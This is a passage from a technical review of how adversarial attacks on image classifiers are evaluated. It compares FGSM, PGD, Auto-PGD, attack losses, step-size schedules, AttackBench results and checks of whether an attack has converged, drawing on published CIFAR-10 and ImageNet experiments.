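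*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of two collapsed CIFAR-10 networks under attack. One had 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. The other had 80.03% under FGSM, 11.40% after ten PGD steps, 6.75% after 20 and 3.74% after 50. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, reduced its accuracy to 0.08%.

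A collapsed network may not even resist FGSM at every step size. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM steps of various lengths to attack a collapsed network that had been trained at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, which they call epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that training at one fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, so they chose ε at random for each image.

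A budget of 8/255 also permits a change of 2/255, so an evaluator could have exposed some of this network's failures by trying FGSM with several step sizes. Part of an iterative attack's advantage is that it visits more than one point. This fits Wong and colleagues' measurements, in which the image changes that PGD used to fool a collapsed network tended to lie between zero and the edge of the budget, whereas FGSM from the original image goes straight to the edge.

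Several explanations of the collapse build on label leaking. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that the one-step change contains information about the label, which comes to dominate the network's predictions. According to *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, some of that information can transfer from one image to another. Zhao and colleagues compare the change to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that makes a network give a predetermined answer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Researchers have not settled on one explanation, but all of these are consistent with a network that has learned to handle one particular attack.

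One-step training remains attractive because it is fast. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step method reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and the best multi-step method reached 50.49%, but the one-step method took only about 42% as long to train. However, Pan and Yao used ten-step PGD to choose which version of each network to keep, so even the one-step methods relied on an iterative test.

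### Where one-step examples do better

One-step examples are more likely than iterative ones to stay misclassified when something changes the image after the attack. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the pages by hand with a phone and classified the cropped photographs with Inception v3. At ε = 16, photographing undid the misclassification for 12.5% of FGSM images, 40.4% of BIM images and 72.2% of those from the iterative least-likely-class attack.

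Each of these tests used only about 100 images, and the overall results were less consistent. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 36.4% of the FGSM photographs and 49.0% of the BIM photographs, but at ε = 4 the order reversed, with 52.9% for FGSM and 48.0% for BIM. FGSM's advantage was much clearer among images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence before printing. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 5.1% of the photographs of these FGSM images, compared with 60.0% for BIM.

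Kurakin and colleagues thought that iterative attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing easily destroy. But their attacks maximised the loss on the digital image and did not account for the camera. They expected an attack that modelled the camera to do better, and iterative attacks could include such a model.

One-step examples can also transfer better to other networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues made examples on one Inception v3 and tried them on another trained from different random starting weights. At ε = 16, 56% of the successful FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. They concluded that one-step attacks were best against a network whose weights the attacker doesn't know, and suggested that iterative attacks overfit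 to the weights they use.

These rates count only examples that fooled the first network, which favours FGSM because FGSM fools that network less often. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every image, the second network misclassified 52% of FGSM images and 51% of BIM images. FGSM remained clearly ahead only on a stricter measure, where the correct class had to drop out of the network's top five predictions. This happened for 28% of FGSM images and 17% of BIM images.

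Mądry and colleagues found no such advantage on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. The network was 67.0% accurate on FGSM examples and 64.2% accurate on seven-step PGD examples made on a separately trained copy. When the copy had been trained on ordinary images, its accuracy against those examples was 85.6% for FGSM and 86.0% for PGD.

Transferred FGSM examples are a useful check even for an evaluator with white-box access. If they fool a network more often than white-box PGD does, PGD has missed adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, and the accuracy measured under PGD overstates the network's robustness.

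## Experiments that change the optimiser

FGSM's failures show that iterating can matter a great deal, but they don't show whether it matters how an attack iterates. When describing their own attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner considered the choice of optimiser "far less important than choosing to use iterative optimization-based methods".

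The claim holds even if optimisers give different results, as long as those differences are much smaller than the difference between one step and many. Athalye and colleagues also ran their attacks to convergence, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps, so slow optimisers had time to match faster ones.

They did not test the claim but cited Mądry and colleagues, who had found that PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses. That finding makes the claim plausible, but Mądry and colleagues had not compared PGD with other optimisers. A proper test changes the update rule or step-size schedule and keeps the loss, the number of steps and the restarts the same.

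### Gradient descent, momentum and Adam

The earliest comparison came before the claim, in 2016, when Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam while developing their attack. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the new one, which speeds up movement in a consistent direction and dampens back-and-forth movement.

Carlini and Wagner tried their attack with standard gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three produced "identical-quality solutions", but Adam converged much faster. They published no figures comparing the three, though they reported that Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

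Carlini later estimated that refinements, including Adam, each gave a gain of about 5%. The original paper reports no gain in quality from Adam, so he may have been thinking of its speed. Even a 5% gain would be small compared with the effect of the choice of loss, which changed the size of the perturbations by a factor of three.

### The same attack with five update rules

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of a fixed size and the same loss, changing only the update rule. They compared PGD's usual step, Adam, ordinary momentum and Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the attack.

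They also trained a small neural network to choose the steps. It receives the current gradient, keeps a memory of earlier ones and returns a direction. Its training rewarded a high loss throughout the attack and penalised directions far from PGD's sign step. Without this penalty, the network learned more slowly and attacked less well.

The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.

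| Defence | PGD | Momentum | Nesterov | Adam | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, ℓ∞ | 58.73% | 59.27% | 59.61% | 58.69% | 58.57% |
| Pre-training, ℓ∞ | 56.77% | 57.12% | 57.20% | 56.77% | 56.63% |
| Overfitting, ℓ∞ | 54.27% | 54.67% | 54.85% | 54.30% | 54.13% |
| FastAT, ℓ∞ | 46.69% | 47.33% | 47.30% | 46.69% | 46.54% |
| Overfitting, ℓ2 | 68.80% | 69.07% | 69.02% | 76.56% | 68.64% |
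| Robustness, ℓ2 | 70.29% | 70.46% | 70.39% | 78.52% | 70.04% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, the best and worst rules differ by about one percentage point at most. Plain PGD beats both kinds of momentum on every network and performs almost the same as Adam. The learned rule improves on PGD by only about 0.15 points. By comparison, replacing FGSM with PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network by about ten points.

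The learned rule gained equally little in a stronger attack. Yang and colleagues tested it on 12 defences, using 100 steps and 20 restarts from specially chosen starting points. It lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.18 points more than ordinary sign steps from the same kind of starting points.

Under the ℓ2 budget, accuracy was about eight points higher under attack by Adam than by PGD. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this gap, but it is probably due to the step size, which they set to 0.025 for every update rule. Adam divides each value's gradient by a running measure of its size. On the first step this leaves only the sign, so under an ℓ∞ budget Adam starts exactly as PGD does.

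An ordinary ℓ2 step of 0.025 has a total length of 0.025, whereas Adam can move each of the 3,072 values by about that much, for a total length of up to 1.39. Yang and colleagues state the ℓ2 budget as 0.1, but 0.5 is more likely, because Croce and Hein (2020) measured similar accuracies for the same two defences at 0.5 in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. With either budget, a single Adam step can overshoot the permitted region, and the projection then shrinks the change to fit, so the attack jumps around the region's edge instead of steadily increasing the loss.

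A smaller step size might remove most of the gap. Carlini and Wagner had shown that Adam can work well in the ℓ2 norm. But an evaluator who replaced PGD's update with Adam's and kept the old step size would have overstated robustness by almost as much as FGSM did on the PGD-trained network.

### Auto-PGD's adaptive step size

Croce and Hein considered the fixed step size itself a weakness of PGD. Large steps explore the permitted region quickly but can't settle on a maximum, while small steps may stay close to a poor one. A fixed step also takes no account of how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. Their attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, so the evaluator only has to choose the number of steps:

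1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range.
2. At each step, add 75% of the new gradient step to 25% of the previous move, and project the result back into the budget.
3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.
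4. After halving, return to the best point found so far.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. A 100-step run has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8 levels, the attack starts with steps of 16 levels. If it halves them at each of the first four checkpoints, they are 1 level after step 70.

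Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without Auto-PGD's momentum. The table shows average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Fixed steps | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six |
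|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Difference of logits | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Rescaled difference of logits | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Auto-PGD's gain is between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Both attacks use the same momentum, so the gain must come from Auto-PGD's changing step size and its returns to the best point. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks where the extreme step of 2ε worked best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking. In Yang and colleagues' 20-step tests on four networks, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.27 points more than fixed-step PGD with the same loss.

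Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that included those of Mądry and colleagues. The runs tended to level off, but always at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. An attack may therefore not have found a maximum even when its loss has stopped rising. This slightly weakens the clustering argument, because PGD runs that share a fixed step size may all level off below the maxima.

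### Why PGD can go round in circles

PGD with a fixed step size can get stuck in a cycle. After the random start, each point fully determines the next, so if PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same sequence of points for the rest of the run.

Suppose all but one of the pixel values have reached the edge of the budget. The loss is highest when the last value has changed by 5 levels, and the attack moves in steps of 2. From 4 levels, the gradient points up and PGD moves to 6, where the gradient points down and PGD moves back to 4. If the loss is 1.9 at both points and 2.1 at 5 levels, and the model misclassifies the image when the loss exceeds 2, PGD will never succeed. Shrinking the steps helps because a single step of 1 level from either point would reach the adversarial example.

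Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used these cycles to save computation. Their program keeps a hash of each point that PGD visits and stops the attack when a hash recurs. Since a cycle contains no adversarial example, stopping early can't change the measured accuracy. They tested 12 defended networks with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 and measured identical accuracies with and without early stopping.

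Early stopping cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet networks and by 42% on the fifth. For images that withstood the attack on those four, the median number of steps before PGD began to repeat itself ranged from 72 to 88 across the networks. The reduction varied more on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, where it was above 95% for two networks and below 2% for two others. Successful attacks usually needed few steps, with a median of three on ImageNet.

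Cycling seems to weaken PGD only slightly on large images. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD came within one percentage point of AutoAttack on four of the five ImageNet networks, though AutoAttack needs much more computation. Two of AutoAttack's four components are versions of Auto-PGD, so neither version can have beaten PGD by more than a point on those networks. AutoAttack's lead over PGD was larger on CIFAR-10 (up to 3 points) and CIFAR-100 (up to 7), but some of that may come from AutoAttack's other losses and methods.

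Doldo and colleagues go further and argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but this is doubtful because their largest margins probably reflect a problem with how Auto-PGD ran. In their tests, PGD beat Auto-PGD by 7 to 11 points on four of seven CIFAR networks. On one of those four, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% under Auto-PGD on the same network with the same budget, which would make it slightly stronger than PGD. On the other three networks, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and Auto-PGD won on two.

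### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, covering 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original developers. It reports 815 experiments, but the runs it itemises add up to 650 (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet).

AttackBench used five CIFAR-10 networks, including an undefended one, one with certified training and one that obstructs the gradient. Of its four ImageNet networks, one was undefended and three were adversarially trained. Every attack ran with its default settings, apart from a few adjustments to fit the limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. AttackBench kept the smallest successful change that each attack found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a different one.

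Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD don't look for the smallest change that succeeds, so Cinà and colleagues ran them at a series of perturbation budgets, ε. They doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one value that worked and one that didn't, then narrowed the gap by binary search. With ten budgets to try, each PGD run had only about 100 steps.

To compare attacks across all budgets, Cinà and colleagues devised an optimality score. For each image, they took the smallest change that any of the attacks had found and treated it as the best known answer. They then plotted robust accuracy against the budget for each attack and for the combined best answers, and computed

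score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the curve for the best answers, ρ is accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best answers fool the network on every image.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the best answers are changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels. Then ε₀ is 8 and A* is the average, 5. Another attack finds changes of 2, 5 and 7 levels but nothing within 8 levels for the last image, which therefore counts as 8. Its area is (2 + 5 + 7 + 8)/4 = 5.5, and its score is (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5), or about 83%. Scores range from 0 for an attack that never succeeds within 8 levels to 100% for one that matches the best answer on every image. The overall score is the average across networks.

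For ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9 on the optimality scale, BIM 94.6 and Auto-PGD 97.5. Iterating therefore gained 31.7 points, about eleven times the 2.9 gained by replacing BIM's fixed steps with Auto-PGD's adaptive ones. These are not percentage points of robust accuracy, but the ratio is what we would expect if Athalye and colleagues' claim is right. On ImageNet, BIM even scored slightly higher than Auto-PGD, 98 against 97.

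Auto-PGD's lead over BIM varied between networks. On one of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, BIM scored 98.3 and Auto-PGD 99.0. On the network that obstructs the gradient, they scored 83.5 and 93.2. Adaptive steps seem to help most when the gradient is hard to follow, though FGSM still scored far below both attacks on that network, at 51.8.

Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, as PGD does by taking the gradient's sign. No attack that ranked first in any norm uses a fixed step size. Adam and momentum are uncommon among the best attacks, although Auto-PGD has a momentum term. These are only correlations, because Cinà and colleagues didn't change one feature at a time. A fixed step also does little harm under an ℓ∞ budget, where both BIM and PGD finished in the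 top five on CIFAR-10.

### ℓ1 and ℓ0 budgets

The evidence supports the claim much less in other norms. The table shows AttackBench's CIFAR-10 scores for a one-step attack, a simple iterative attack and the highest-scoring attack. BIM's ℓ2 score is its average over the five networks.

| Budget | One step | Simple iterative attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 62.9 (FGSM) | 94.6 (BIM) | 97.6 (targeted Auto-PGD) |
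| ℓ2 | 37.9 (FGSM adapted to ℓ2) | 88.3 (BIM) | 92.9 (DDN) |
| ℓ1 | 28.0 (FGSM adapted to ℓ1) | 55.6 (PGD) | 93.2 (PDPGD) |
| ℓ0 | Not tested | 66.7 (PGD-ℓ0) | 98.4 (σ-zero) |

Under an ℓ2 budget, iterating gains about 50 points, and using the best method, DDN, gains only another 5. DDN adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately.

Under an ℓ1 budget, by contrast, the choice of iterative method matters more than iteration itself. Iterating gains 28 points, while replacing plain PGD with PDPGD, a primal-dual method, gains 38. Part of the 38-point gap could arise because PGD has to divide its steps among the budgets it searches, whereas PDPGD looks for the smallest change directly. But a version of Auto-PGD designed for ℓ1 goes through the same search and scored 90.9. Plain PGD's poor result fits the CleverHans developers' warning about ℓ1 steps.

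All the attacks compared under an ℓ0 budget are iterative, but their results still vary widely. PGD-ℓ0 and σ-zero differ by 31.7 points, as much as FGSM and BIM do under ℓ∞, and by 60.6 points on ImageNet.

PDPGD and σ-zero differ from PGD both in their update rules and in how they set up the problem. If "optimiser" means only the update rule and step-size schedule, these results don't strictly refute the claim. They do refute the broader advice an evaluator might take from it, that any iterative attack is good enough. Athalye and colleagues tested defences only in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, where AttackBench's results support them.

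### One attack, several programs

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in performance than two different attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget, BIM averaged 88.3 on CIFAR-10 with the Foolbox library's implementation but only 22.6 with the ART library's. The ART version used hundreds of steps, yet it scored lower than a single gradient step. Someone who tested only that version might have concluded that iterating makes an attack weaker.

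Auto-PGD's scores varied almost as much between implementations. On ImageNet, the AdvLib version scored 95.9 under an ℓ2 budget and the original code scored 36.2, a gap of 59.7 points. Under ℓ∞, the scores were 97 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two implementations use different losses by default, so the gap doesn't reflect code quality alone.

For ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9 and ART's version scored about 26. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original uses one. Extra restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the permitted computation before the search reached smaller perturbation budgets.

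In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that the TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD stopped after one forward pass, without computing a gradient, when it was given many images at once. It matched the original when given one image at a time. Several other attacks crashed, including a version of DeepFool that failed on certain labels. They advise evaluators to check an attack's code carefully before relying on its results.

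### Small differences and rankings

A gain of one or two points can matter because many defences differ in accuracy by less than that. Croce and Hein ranked 25 CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255 by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and 11 of them were less than one point ahead of the next. A stronger optimiser can reorder such a ranking if it lowers the accuracy of some defences more than others.

The risk is greater when developers use different attacks. In Yang and colleagues' ℓ2 tests, the Robustness defence was about 1.5 points more accurate than the Overfitting defence under PGD. If one team had tested Overfitting with Adam and another had tested Robustness with PGD, Overfitting would have appeared more than six points ahead.

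Published rankings have contained errors of this kind. Rice et al., Hendrycks et al. and Alayrac et al. reported accuracies of 58%, 57.4% and 56.3% for their defences. Croce and Hein measured 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03% under AutoAttack, which reverses the order. AutoAttack is an ensemble that changes the loss as well as the optimiser, but Auto-PGD alone, with ordinary cross-entropy, gave the same corrected order (57.00%, 57.23% and 60.17%) because all three defences had faced the same attack.

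## Experiments that change the loss, the number of steps and the code

In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks, replacing PGD's fixed step size with Auto-PGD's adaptive one lowered average accuracy by 0.84 points when both attacks used cross-entropy loss. Keeping Auto-PGD but replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on logits lowered it by another 4.5 to 5.5 points. The number of steps and restarts and the details of the code can also affect a result more than the optimiser does.

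### Seven objectives for one attack

While designing their attack, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives that are meant to fall as the network's output gets closer to a chosen wrong answer. They ran each one on 1,000 MNIST examples with the same optimiser and the same search for the constant c. The table shows the results for random target classes.

| Objective | Success rate | Average ℓ2 change when successful |
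|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Best rival's probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Best rival's logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 |
| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The second and third objectives have low averages only because the averages exclude failed attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used the hardest target class for each image, attacks with these two objectives succeeded less than 20% of the time, while attacks with either logit objective always succeeded.

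Carlini and Wagner wrote that the best and worst objectives differed in quality by a factor of three, and called cross-entropy the worst. Their figures don't quite support this. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with changes about 25% larger than those of the best objective, while three of the probability objectives failed about half the time. The logarithm of the target's probability is closely related to cross-entropy but came within about 3% of the best objective, and they don't explain why it did so much better than cross-entropy.

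### Why cross-entropy stalls on confident models

On distilled networks, cross-entropy's gradient vanished because the model gave the correct class almost all the probability. A developer can cause the same problem without distillation, even by accident, by multiplying all the logits by a constant. In the table, the logits start at 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, and are then multiplied by 10 and by 200. The second column gives the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit.

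| Logits | Cross-entropy gradients | Margin loss | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | −0.33, 0.24, 0.09 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | −0.000045, 0.000045, 0.000000002 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | 0, 0, 0 (after rounding) | −200 | −0.5 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the tiny values in the second row do not necessarily weaken the attack. In the third row the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

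The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient is always −1 for the correct logit and +1 for the leading wrong one. Croce and Hein point out that its size still depends on the scale of the logits, which an extreme rescaling could in principle exploit. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss instead:

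DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator scale equally. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model's answer is correct.

The ratio can also rise without bringing the model closer to a mistake. If the third logit in the example falls from 0 to −2 while the others stay at 2 and 1, the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.25, but the correct class is still ahead by 1.

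Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry in its cross-entropy gradient was zero, so 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. The next table compares losses on this network and three others, using Auto-PGD with a budget of about 8/255. In the last column, the attack targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

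| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

The DLR attack had five restarts and the cross-entropy attack apparently had none, but that difference is unlikely to explain gaps of 22 to 89 points. On Mądry and colleagues' network, cross-entropy did slightly better than the untargeted DLR loss, so an evaluator who tested only that network would have seen no reason to change the loss.

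The ratio loss can also fail. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a detector that gives nearly equal scores to all classes when an image is unlike its training data. The loss's denominator then becomes extremely small, and the loss stops being useful. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with the ratio loss and to 2% with cross-entropy. On another detector, the figures were 68% and 3%. Running both losses is therefore safer than looking for a single best one.

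### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

The margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if no perturbation within the budget can raise that class above the correct one. Gowal and colleagues avoid this with MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately for each wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y. In their one-variable example, two MultiTargeted runs always succeed, whereas two ordinary runs succeed 75% of the time.

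Gowal and colleagues proved that targeting each wrong class separately works for every linear model under an ℓ∞ budget. The difference between two logits is then a linear function, so any local maximum within the budget is also the global maximum. The margin loss takes the largest of several linear functions, so it can have several local maxima. The researchers generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and ran ordinary PGD twice on each vulnerable input. It succeeded 96.16% of the time overall, but only 92.39% when just one wrong class was within reach. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is weakest on them.

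MultiTargeted's advantage over ordinary PGD on deep networks depends on how close to linear the networks are. With the same number of gradient computations, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. On their MNIST network, which is much less linear near the images, it did slightly worse than PGD, leaving accuracy at 88.43% compared with 88.21%.

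Small gains like these can still change how two defences compare. An ImageNet network with extra "denoising" layers seemed more robust than a similar one without them under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### When rival classes take turns

A targeted attack can have the opposite problem, because the target's logit must exceed that of every other class. Suppose the target's logit is 1.0 and two other classes have logits of 1.2 and 1.1. The margin loss pushes down only the higher of these two. If that logit falls to 1.1 while the other rises to 1.2, the attack has made no progress, and the next step may reverse the change.

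Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, found that this happens often. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images on each of two defended networks. For 226 images on one network and 265 on the other, there was some budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

Their minimal-difference loss adds up the leads of all the classes that are ahead of the target. In the example, the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the attack lowers the scores of both leading classes at once. With this loss, Auto-PGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples on average than with other losses, depending on the dataset and the network.

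Lin and colleagues then replaced the rest of the attack. Their new version lets the image leave the budget during the search, adds a penalty when it does, and uses Adam instead of sign steps. It found only another 0.3% to 1.3%, although it cut the running time by 11% to 19%. Changing the loss therefore tended to help more than changing the update rule and the handling of the budget together.

### High loss without a mistake

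Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack without any rounding, because a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two attacks altered the same CIFAR-10 image. One raised the loss to 1.196, but the network still classified the image correctly, with 30% probability for the correct class and 20% for its closest rival. The other fooled the network with a loss of only 1.057, as the correct class received 35% and a wrong one 57%. An attack that moved from the second altered image to the first would raise the loss but make the network's answer correct again.

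To measure how common this is, Liu and colleagues looked for images on which PGD failed and a Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. They found 190 for one adversarially trained network, and PGD had reached a higher average loss on them than the other attack. The clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues offered as evidence for PGD therefore can't rule out better attacks, even if every run reaches the highest possible loss.

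The Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) attack keeps PGD's sign step but changes the loss as it runs. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. In the next four stages, it aims to raise the probability of the leading wrong class by pushing down the second, third, fourth and fifth most probable classes in turn. A 500-step run goes through the five stages four times, with 25 steps per stage.

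Liu and colleagues ran four attacks on ResNet-34 networks with four kinds of adversarial training, using CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. Each attack had 500 steps in total. The success rates below are averages over the four networks.

| Attack | Success rate | Gain over PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% | – |
| Auto-PGD (ten runs of 50 steps) | 50.1% | 0.8 points |
| Carlini–Wagner, limited to the same budget | 52.5% | 3.2 points |
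| SDM | 54.3% | 5.0 points |

The older attack achieves more than half of SDM's gain. That gain over PGD also varied with the defence, from 2.2 points on the network with standard adversarial training to about 6 on each of the others. PGD ran once for 500 steps here, although its loss usually levels off much sooner, so restarts might have made better use of the same computation.

### Adversarial logit pairing

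Even with a suitable loss, an attack can stop too early. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed a defence for ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). It trains a network to give similar logits to an image and to its adversarial version, by minimising

loss(x) + λ · D(logits of x, logits of x + δ*)

where δ* is the change found by an attack, D is a distance and λ sets the weight of the second term. They reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training, and described the result as state of the art. Two of the three had themselves introduced BIM.

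Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started with the defence's own evaluation code, which ran PGD for 20 steps by default. Raising the number to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if it converged. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.6% of the images. When the attack aimed for any wrong answer instead of a chosen one, accuracy was 0.1%.

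Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why the short attack had failed. The defence sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier near the original image, so PGD needed more steps to increase it, but the attack still succeeded. At ε = 16/255, an undefended network also had almost no accuracy left.

It is unclear how much of the fall from 27.9% to 0.6% was due to the extra steps. The defence's developers accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own figures came from other, unreleased networks.

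A test by Pintor and colleagues isolates the number of steps better. They attacked an ensemble of networks that Pang and colleagues had developed and tested with only ten steps of PGD. On 100 images, the ensemble's accuracy was 48% after ten steps and zero after 100. With a step size of 0.003, ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.030, so the short attack could not have reached the edge of the 0.031 budget from the original image.

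### Has the attack converged?

The usual check, given in the 2019 guidelines, is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack breaks more images. Engstrom and colleagues ran a more demanding version, increasing the steps from 20 to 100, and it exposed the problem straight away.

Pintor and colleagues propose a check that needs only one run. It records the best loss reached so far and calculates the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more for an image, they treat the attack on that image as unfinished. For example, if the best loss rises from 0.2 to 2.2 during a run and 0.1 of that rise comes in the last ten steps, the share is 5%, so the attack should continue. A ten-step attack that makes any progress fails this check, because its last ten steps are the whole run.

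Neither check detects an attack that makes no progress from the start. In Pintor and colleagues' test, a distilled network kept 95% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss. The share of improvement in the last ten steps was exactly zero, so the attack appeared to have converged.

Removing the budget can reveal this fault. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any image into one of another class, so an attack that still fails must have something wrong with it. Pintor and colleagues found that the unlimited attack failed on all ten images they tried on the distilled network. It also failed on at least two out of ten for each of six more recent defences, and they called those evaluations unreliable. These failures are a reason to try other attacks on the networks, but they don't show that the accuracy measured within the budget is wrong.

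An average loss curve is weaker evidence of convergence than a check on each image. In Durgule's 20-step attacks on clothing pictures, the average loss levelled off early, but the network trained at ε = 0.1 still classified some images correctly for many steps before it got them wrong. With a shorter attack, the network would have seemed robust on those images, even if the average loss had already levelled off.

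Durgule's evidence that loss curves indicate little about robustness mixes results from two perturbation budgets. The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks had similar accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. Their accuracies differed widely only at ε = 0.2, where they were 8.35% and 68.24%. The similar curves are therefore roughly to be expected, and the study does not show that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness at the same budget.

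### What restarts add

If one run from a random point succeeds on an image with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of r runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^r

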